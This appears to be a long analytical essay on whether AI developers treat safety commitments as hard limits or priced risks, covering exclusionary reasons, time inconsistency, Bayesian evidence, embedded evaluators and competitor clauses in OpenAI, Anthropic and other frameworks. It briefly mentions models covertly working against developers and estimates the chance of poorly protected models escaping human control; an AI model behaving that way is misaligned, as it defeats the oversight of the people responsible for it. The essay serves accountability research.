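The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a duty, unlike a price, can rule out acting on an otherwise good reason. *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* (Kiesewetter, 2024) discusses in detail one of his examples, in which Colin promises his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. Colin would love to leave his job and write a book, but he can't afford to if the boy goes to a private school. This is a good reason against the private school, but because of his promise, Colin may not act on it.

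Raz called the promise an "exclusionary reason", meaning a reason not to act for certain other reasons. The promise excludes Colin's book as a reason, however badly he wants to write it, whereas a very strong ordinary reason would be weighed against the book and outweigh it.

Excluding a reason does not make it disappear. Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that a parent who makes such a promise and then has to choose a distant, expensive school still faces the fees and the long journey. Similarly, a developer that treats its pause commitment as a hard limit can regret losing $360 million and complain about it to its shareholders, but it can't use the loss as a reason to release the model. A company could put this exclusion into practice by keeping sales forecasts out of the meeting that decides whether the safeguards are ready.

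Heuer also points out that you can keep a promise for any reason, but you must not break one for an excluded reason. If you promised to meet a friend for lunch, it's fine to go because you like the restaurant. A developer that waits partly because waiting makes it look good has therefore done nothing wrong. The important question is whether it would still wait if waiting made it look foolish.

### Some hard cases

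A hard limit can have an emergency exception without becoming a price. Someone who makes Heuer's lunch promise may not skip lunch because they are tired or get a better invitation, but they may if an elderly relative urgently needs help. A developer might likewise promise to withhold a model unless a government asked for it to help stop an attack on hospitals. The promise would still be a hard limit if the company wrote the exception in advance and could not invoke it merely because waiting had become expensive.

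Contract law excuses people from some promises because of cost, but only if the cost is unexpected and extraordinary. M serves the same purpose in the definition of a hard limit. A competitor launching three weeks before a developer does might be very expensive for the developer, but it is foreseeable, so it would not qualify.

A price can also be so high that nobody ever pays it. If breaking a promise has an expected cost of $5 billion and waiting never costs more than $500 million, a developer that only compares costs will always wait. Its behaviour meets the definition of a hard limit, which may satisfy a regulator. But that behaviour depends on the expected cost staying high. If the chance of discovery falls to a twentieth of what it was, the expected cost falls to $250 million, and the developer will break the promise whenever waiting costs more than that. The promise is therefore better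 described as a priced risk with a high price.

A developer can escape a promise more cheaply by keeping it in letter only. Suppose a developer has promised to wait until its misuse filter passes a test, and replaces the test with an easier one. Because it hasn't openly broken its promise, it might expect the embarrassment to cost only $30 million, compared with $200 million for an open breach. A priced-risk firm would then prefer the easier test to a six-week delay costing $120 million. Both firms in the two-firm example waited at that cost only because the example didn't include this option. In practice, the two kinds of firm may act differently well before either openly breaks a promise.

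The most awkward case is a company that lawfully amends its promise the day before it would have to keep it. Such a promise gives the public very little, because the company can drop it at the last minute for any reason. Yet the company hasn't breached it, since the policy always allowed amendments. Like the widget seller, the company can say it promised either to pause or to change the policy.

An amendment should be judged by whether the company would have made the same change if waiting had cost it nothing. A company that finds its test is measuring the wrong thing has a reason to replace the test even when no launch depends on it. But if it amends the promise to avoid a $360 million delay, it has treated the promise as a priced risk, with L reduced to whatever criticism the amendment attracts. Real amendments, such as Anthropic's in February 2026, need checking against both possibilities.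 A developer could avoid much of the suspicion by applying each amendment only to models it had not yet begun to train.

### Binding oneself in advance

A company can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect houses there. But once the houses are there, building the dams makes sense. People expect this, so they build the houses.

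A pause commitment has the same structure. Suppose a promise to pause would bring a developer contracts and new staff worth $100 million if people believed it. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance the developer will have to pause, which would cost it $360 million. The expected cost is $72 million, so the developer would gain $28 million on average by making the promise and always keeping it.

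But when the time comes to pause, the developer already has its $100 million. Waiting would now cost it $360 million and breaking its word would cost $200 million, so if it treats the promise as a priced risk, it will break it. Customers and recruits who foresee this won't believe the promise, and the developer will never get the $100 million. A company that cares only about money can therefore have a financial reason to want a hard limit.

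The economist Thomas Schelling described a possible solution to this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The threat of blackmail would then give the victim a reason to keep his promise, so the kidnapper could more safely let him go.

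A developer could similarly deposit $300 million with an independent trustee, who would have access to the test results and would give the money away if the company released the model too early. This would raise L from $200 million to at least $500 million, so even a priced-risk firm would wait through the $360 million delay, though not through a $600 million one. To remove the option of releasing early altogether, the developer would have to give someone outside the company the power to block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept that decision for themselves in their safety policies.

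### When keeping a promise does harm

A company that keeps its promises regardless of the consequences will sometimes keep one it shouldn't. A crude test might flag a harmless model, and customers would needlessly go without it for six weeks. Or the company might withhold a model that could have helped hospitals find security flaws before criminals did.

Some philosophers doubt that excluding good reasons in this way makes sense. Kiesewetter argues that people ought to do whatever they have most reason to do, counting all their reasons. In his view, when someone cannot satisfy both an exclusionary reason and the reason that tips the balance, the exclusionary reason cannot prevail. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that good practical reasoning never needs exclusionary reasons.

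Both arguments show that companies may be wrong to decide in the way Raz described, but not that they can't. Kydland and Prescott's problem also gives a developer a reason to become a company that keeps its promises, even if it will occasionally regret keeping one. That is a good argument for adopting a hard limit, though a hospital that needed the model may still be harmed when the developer keeps to it.

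A better answer is for the promise to exclude only some reasons for breaking it. A pause commitment can rule out lost sales and market share as reasons to release a model early, but still allow an override if keeping it would seriously harm other people, just as the elderly relative's emergency overrides lunch. In the false alarm case, the company needs a better test, which it can develop during the pause.

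A safety promise can exclude commercial losses as a reason to break it only if the company can separate those losses from harm to everyone else, and AI developers often say that they can't. An executive may argue that if a careful company falls behind, less careful ones will lead the industry and everyone will be in more danger. The argument could be correct, but it turns lost market share, which the promise was meant to exclude, into a public harm that can override the promise. A developer that accepts this argument whenever waiting gets expensive is treating its promise as a priced risk, even if its executives sincerely believe the argument.

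## What evidence could tell a hard limit from a price

A calculating firm treats its promises as priced risks, while a principled firm treats most of them as hard limits. An incompetent firm may intend to keep all its promises but still fail to keep some. Someone with inside access would expect to find different evidence at each kind of firm.

| Evidence | Calculating firm | Principled firm | Incompetent firm |
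|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise gets more expensive | Breaks it more often | Keeps it, unless it objects to the rule itself | Breaks cheap and expensive promises alike |
| Test results near a threshold | Pile up just below the line | Fall on both sides | Have gaps where nobody ran the test |
| Changes to the rules | Loosens them shortly before they would apply | Loosens or tightens them when it learns something | Makes them late or inconsistently |
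| Safeguards run late | Cuts the safeguards | Moves the launch | Finds out after the launch |
| Breaches | Reports those that outsiders would find anyway | Reports hidden ones too | Doesn't know about many of them |
| Internal papers | Weigh lost sales against the cost of getting caught | Argue about whether the safeguards are adequate | Show confusion about who is responsible |
| Safety staff object to a launch | Overrules them if the launch is valuable enough | Waits, or answers the objection | Never asked them |

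Real companies won't fit neatly into one column, and most of these signs also have innocent explanations.

### Costs, thresholds and rule changes

The most direct test is whether a company keeps its promises less often as they get more expensive. If a developer waits for its safeguards when no rival is close to launching, but releases without them when one is, it appears to be treating its promise as a priced risk. The comparison works best when the promise and the people deciding are the same both times. Comparing different promises is less reliable, because expensive promises also tend to be difficult. A few employees can write a report in a few weeks, but protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service may take years and still fail. A firm could therefore keep its cheap promises and break its expensive ones because it is incompetent.

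Scores clustered just below a capability threshold are hard to interpret, because an honest developer would also see them as its models improved and approached the threshold. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60 points on some test, and its last five models all scored between 55 and 59. If scores near the threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of all five falling below it would be only 1 in 32, but that assumption may not hold when models are improving. It would be more suspicious if a model first scored 62 and then 58 after the developer changed the scoring. An investigator would need the results of every run, including unpublished ones.

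Many thresholds are judgments that the company makes about itself rather than scores. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Careful reviewers can disagree about this, so the finding is not evidence that Anthropic skewed its judgment. But it does mean that whether a model has crossed a threshold may depend on who is judging.

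The important detail of a rule change is its timing, which Anthropic makes fairly easy to check by publishing a dated list of changes to its policy. On July 8, 2026, it revised its threshold for automated AI research so that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were making research dramatically faster but other factors were holding overall progress constant or slowing it. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". The change matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply mainly around models that reach this threshold. A principled firm might well make such a change, but a calculating firm would give the same explanation, so an investigator would want to know how close to the threshold Anthropic thought its models were in early July.

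### Deadlines, confessions and vetoes

Safeguards often run late, and a company then has to decide whether to delay the launch or cut back the safeguards. If a developer planned four weeks of safety testing and cut it to one because it had already announced a launch date, it weakened its safeguards to meet the deadline. Outsiders can see this only if they have the original plan. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its safety goals, keeps the old versions online, and has promised to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it can't meet it. Anyone can compare the versions to see which goals slipped, but they can't tell from this whether a launch was the cause.

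A company's report of its own breach is stronger evidence of honesty if nobody else would have discovered the breach, because a calculating company will also confess when it expects a journalist to publish the story. If a company reports no breaches, it may have had none or may have hidden them. Anthropic has promised to describe in its risk reports any noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards. If an employee reports a breach of the policy and Anthropic confirms that the breach involved a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell its board but can choose whether to tell the public.

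Internal documents could show the company's reasons directly. A memo that mentions the cost of waiting proves little, because a company with a hard limit can still regret that cost. A slide that compares six weeks of lost sales with the likely press coverage, and recommends a launch on that basis, is much stronger evidence that the company treats its commitment as a priced risk. The absence of such a slide is weaker evidence of a hard limit, because executives who expect a lawsuit learn to discuss these trade-offs in person.

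The last test is whether safety staff can stop a launch and whether they ever have. Anthropic's policy contains no example of the staff member in charge of it blocking a launch, but one wouldn't expect a policy document to include one. An unused veto may be so effective that engineers fix problems before anyone needs it, or it may be worthless. An investigator would want a list of every time safety staff recommended waiting, what the company stood to lose by waiting, and what the executives did.

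### How much a kept promise proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show how much a kept promise should change an outsider's mind. Let B mean that a developer treats its promises as hard limits, and K that it kept a particular promise. Then

P(B | K) = P(K | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(K | B) × P(B) + P(K | not B) × P(not B)]

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer is binding, meaning that it treats its promises as hard limits, or calculating. The developer then publishes a safety report on time, as promised. A binding firm would do this 95% of the time, allowing for accidents, and a calculating firm 90% of the time, because the report costs so little. The outsider's belief that the developer is binding should rise to

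0.95 × 0.5 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 51%

Now suppose the developer instead delays a valuable model for six weeks because its safeguards aren't ready. A binding firm might do this 90% of the time and a calculating firm 30% of the time, which gives

0.90 × 0.5 ÷ (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 75%

Keeping about twenty easy promises would provide as much evidence as keeping this one hard promise. Twenty may be too few, because that figure assumes each easy promise is separate evidence, and one diligent employee might be responsible for all of them.

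Seeing a firm break the expensive promise would be even more informative. A firm that treats its commitments as binding would break it 10% of the time and a calculating firm 70% of the time, so the probability that this firm treats its commitments as binding would fall from 50% to 12.5%.

This leaves out incompetence. Suppose the outsider starts by considering the three explanations equally likely, and thinks an incompetent firm would break the expensive promise 60% of the time. After a breach, the chance that the firm is calculating is 50% and the chance that it is incompetent is 43%, which are too close to tell the two apart. But if the firm also breaks a cheap promise, which an incompetent firm might do 40% of the time, incompetence becomes the most likely explanation, at 76%. A missed report that would have cost almost nothing can therefore help explain a much more serious failure.

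These percentages are invented. Someone who thinks a calculating firm would wait out the six-week delay 70% of the time, perhaps because it fears a scandal, should raise their confidence that the commitment is a hard limit only from 50% to 56% when the developer waits.

### Why the evidence is thin

Few companies train the most capable models, and each has faced few decisions in which keeping a promise was clearly expensive. With so few cases, one unexpected decision can undo most of what an observer has learned. On the same figures, the estimate for a developer that kept two expensive promises and broke a third would be 56%, not far from where it started.

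Outsiders also rarely know what a company gave up to keep a promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That may be true, but readers can't check it without sales forecasts and launch plans that the company keeps private.

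Launches also slip for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer may be short of computer chips, or the model may write bad code. If the launch would have been six weeks late anyway, waiting for the safeguards cost nothing, but the developer can still present the delay as a sacrifice. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the six-week delay was expensive and a 50% chance that it was as cheap as publishing a report. The chance of waiting is then 92.5% for a binding firm and 60% for a calculating one, so the delay raises the outsider's belief that the firm is binding from 50% to only 61%, instead of 75%. The best remedy would be a record of the planned launch date made before anyone found the safety problem.

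### Who could supply the missing evidence

Outside auditors could check some of this. Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right executives approved a risk report and that staff complaints reached the board. This would be a good way to catch an incompetent firm, but a firm that treats its commitments as priced risks could pass easily, because following procedures usually requires little sacrifice.

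Reviewers who examine the company's reasoning can go further. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review that accounted for expected changes to the report. It expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version. Anthropic's policy requires such an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

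Employees may know when the company planned to launch and when the safety tests finished. Anthropic lets its employees report suspected breaches anonymously and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. A whistleblower can reveal a decision that no auditor thought to ask about, but may have seen only part of it. Employees who were satisfied with the decision have little reason to come forward. Courts can require a company to hand over documents that nobody would leak, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

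Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, could in principle see the evidence while the developer is making a decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit them, partly to verify that developers keep their safety commitments. Banking offers a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses too much. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all internal deployment, and some arise long before a release.

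### What evaluators have seen so far

Outsiders' access to Anthropic has grown quickly. For a 2025 review, the company gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

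Giving reviewers more access has not always meant that the public learns more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's older terms and saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out two weeks later. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the removals and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the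 reasoning.

OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project whose access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

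Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. If they are approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

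In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had treated the job as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A company learning how to host outsiders safely might reasonably start small, but a calculating firm would too, and it might never expand their access. The follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 will therefore be more informative than the pilot.

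The bigger limitation for judging promises is that OpenAI's assessors are mainly studying how its models behave and whether its safeguards would catch bad behaviour. This could reveal that a model has crossed a threshold or that a safeguard doesn't work. To learn why executives chose a launch date, someone would also have to look at the launch plans, the sales forecasts and the safety team's objections.

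An evaluator also needs a claim specific enough to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around such claims. For a pause commitment, a developer could claim that in the past year it never launched a model while its safety staff had an unresolved objection. An evaluator with the right documents could check whether that was true.

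Evaluators may also change the behaviour they came to observe. If their presence raises the chance of discovery from one in five to four in five, and discovery would cost the company $400 million, the expected loss from breaking a promise rises from $80 million to $320 million. A company that weighs its promises against such losses might then accept a delay it would otherwise have skipped. The public would be safer while the evaluators stayed, but it would be harder to know what the company would do after they left.

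## Promises that depend on what competitors do

An evaluator who found that a developer had launched a model without its usual safeguards would still have to check whether the developer's policy allowed this. Several policies contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards, or excuses it from raising them, because of what rivals do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, studied these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. They found the idea, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen policies that developers had published by October 2025. (They counted Shanghai AI Lab, which is why their total is one higher than METR's.)

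### Marginal risk

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already impose. Absolute risk is the total. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that could help someone carry out a biological attack. The table gives invented figures for the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year. If neither model existed, that chance would be 1%.

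| | Rival's safeguards are strong | Rival's safeguards are weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's safeguards are strong** | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| **Developer's safeguards are weak** | 3.0% | 3.2% |

A developer that weakens its safeguards raises the chance of an attack by 1.8 percentage points if its rival's safeguards are strong, but by only 0.2 points if they are already weak, because most would-be attackers could use the rival's model anyway. Once both have weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that fixing its own would lower the risk by only 0.2 points, although fixing both would lower it by 2 points.

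Measuring risk against a baseline is often sensible, since nobody can estimate the absolute chance of a rare catastrophe very well. A developer might compare its new model with its previous one, or with the tools people had in 2023. Williams and colleagues thought a competitor was an unusual baseline. They found it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

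### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI had no competitor clause in its 2023 framework and added one in April 2025. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, such as biology or cybersecurity, if it meets four conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

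The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Two developers with this clause could not both use it against each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new framework, welcomed the clause partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But it expressed no trust that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rivals.

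Competitors also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary launch are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI did not attach the four conditions to this judgment, so a rival's poorly protected model could make a launch look more acceptable without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

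OpenAI may soon replace the clause. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But on September 1 it was still applying the framework to its new model, Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version. Alongside that framework, OpenAI uses a newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Under the newer framework, OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures reduce the risk. This rule makes no exception for what competitors do.

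### Anthropic's exception becomes a condition

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a much narrower exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help stop it. The company would do so only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency condition with one more likely to be met. Williams and colleagues document that Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to invest significantly in making the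 case to the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay safer than the other developer, and it could act on a forecast of what that developer would do.

Under both versions, Anthropic had a general duty to pause, but a rival's behaviour could release it from that duty. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the duty because Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Whether Anthropic has promised to delay at all now depends on what rivals do. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, covers three situations. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that has passed the threshold for automated AI research.

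| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
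| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. Anthropic has written that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves it free to decide either way.

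The second situation may also be rare, because a single careless competitor is enough to rule it out. Suppose Anthropic had five relevant competitors, and there was an independent 80% chance that each could make a strong argument for safety. The chance that all five could would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all of them, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgment.

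OpenAI and Anthropic therefore treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI's clause applies only if it can confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak, so uncertainty leaves its own safeguards in place. Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply if the company has no clear lead and can't establish that its rivals' safeguards are strong.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind did not mention competitors in its first framework. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept a narrower provision on protecting model weights from theft, which allows it to lower its recommended level of security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This is easier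 to defend than weakening a misuse filter, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equivalent is easier to get. Google DeepMind also said that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model meets the definition, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test. For its High threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new release doesn't change whether OpenAI's model has crossed the threshold.

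The other two of the six companies in which Williams and colleagues identified a comparison with competitors were Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft considers what a model adds to freely downloadable ones, and Amazon considers what a model adds to existing tools. Elon Musk's xAI had also published a framework by October 2025, but it was not among the six.

### When matching a rival increases risk

A developer that wants to lower its safeguards without increasing the total risk has to get three judgments right. The first is whether the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. A model's danger is hard to judge even for the developer that built it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results that are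 incomplete, exaggerated or produced with different methods.

Next, the developer has to show that its rival's safeguards are weaker, although rivals may keep some of them secret. Finally, it has to show that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues warn that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. Pressure to launch gives a developer a reason to make both mistakes.

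Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three for deliberate misuse: would-be attackers must know that the rival's dangerous model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They considered the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker might know only the most famous chatbot, or lack the computers and skill to run a downloadable model. An attacker can also use two models with different strengths for a plan that neither model could complete alone.

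Accidents are different because they usually increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a rival's model has 50 million users and gives dangerously bad health advice to one user in a million, harming 50 people. If a developer with 200 million users lowers its safeguards to the same standard, it will harm another 200 people, and the harm the rival already causes does not reduce that number.

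The argument for matching competitors is weakest for models that might escape human control. If two poorly protected models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The total risk could be higher if escaped models helped each other, for instance by exchanging code.

Small increases in risk also add up. If five developers each accept an extra 0.2 percentage points, together they add a full point, even though each may have judged its own share reasonably. Williams and colleagues think standards could also collapse quickly if one developer's defection leads several others to lower their safeguards at once.

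A developer that weakens its safeguards because a rival has done so could also face legal trouble. It would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had previously put safeguards in place. Blaming the rival may not protect it from liability either. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each company could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some places would still hold all of them liable.

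### A price or a limit with a stated scope

An advantage of a competitor clause is that the company wrote this exception to its hard limit in advance. But for the limit to stay hard, the company must also be unable to use the exception merely because waiting has become expensive, and a rival's launch is the kind of event that has that effect.

In the earlier example of a six-week delay, the priced-risk firm waited when the delay cost $20 million a week but released its model when it cost $60 million. Suppose the cost rose because a rival had released a similar model without safeguards. A company that treats its promise as a hard limit, but has a competitor clause, might then release its model too.

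The two companies would act differently if the rival launched a well-protected model. Waiting would be just as expensive, since customers would still leave for the rival, but the clause wouldn't apply. The company with a hard limit would keep waiting, while the other would release its model or persuade itself that the rival's safeguards were worse than they looked. A delay that is expensive for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a large customer threatening to cancel, would also help distinguish them.

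By this standard, OpenAI's clause describes a limit with a stated scope. OpenAI can invoke the clause only because a rival's safeguards are weak, regardless of what OpenAI stands to lose, and it must still stay safer than the rival. The limit is weaker in ordinary launches, where the Safety Advisory Group can consider other companies' models without OpenAI having to announce that it is making an exception.

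Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead is closer to a priced risk than a binding commitment, because it depends on a lead that shrinks while Anthropic waits. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to finish its safeguards, the promise could expire with three months of work left. Anthropic can reply that once a careless rival has caught up, waiting no longer keeps the danger out of the world. That may be right, but promising to use its lead for safety work is still a weaker commitment than promising to wait until the model is safe. The promise to match careful competitors is firmer, because it does not end when waiting starts to hurt Anthropic.

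### Who decides, and who can change the rules

The wording of a competitor clause matters less if the people who want to launch also decide whether it applies. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Its leaders also appoint the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms. The leaders can make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicted that neither the group nor the board would stop something the leadership wanted.

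OpenAI uses much the same process to amend the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and then the leadership decides. An executive who found the four conditions inconvenient could therefore approve removing them, though the board could intervene.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide on their own. But if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because Anthropic needs these approvals before it can rely on marginal risk, whereas OpenAI can rely on it unless its board intervenes.

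Anthropic must also explain its reasoning in the risk report if it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. It has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers could at least see which argument the company had used. But the policy does not define a "major role", so a company that wanted to avoid the extra approval could describe the comparison as a minor consideration.

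The Trust has less power over the rules themselves. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board could therefore abolish the Trust's veto over marginal-risk decisions without the Trust's consent. Anthropic has to publish any new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to publish it earlier. It revised the policy four times in the four and a half months after the February rewrite. One of those revisions gave the Trust new powers to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

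### Limits that developers would share

In the example with two developers, neither can reduce the risk much alone, but together they could cut it from 3.2% to 1.2%. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits could rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

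If a model assigned probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N pieces of text that actually came next, its loss and perplexity are

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each one a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A common limit might therefore be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they meet certain safety conditions.

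On November 30, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman made a broader case for shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary on it, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Each limit would indeed end once a developer had shown enough safeguards, but so would any pause commitment. The harder problem is who would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient.

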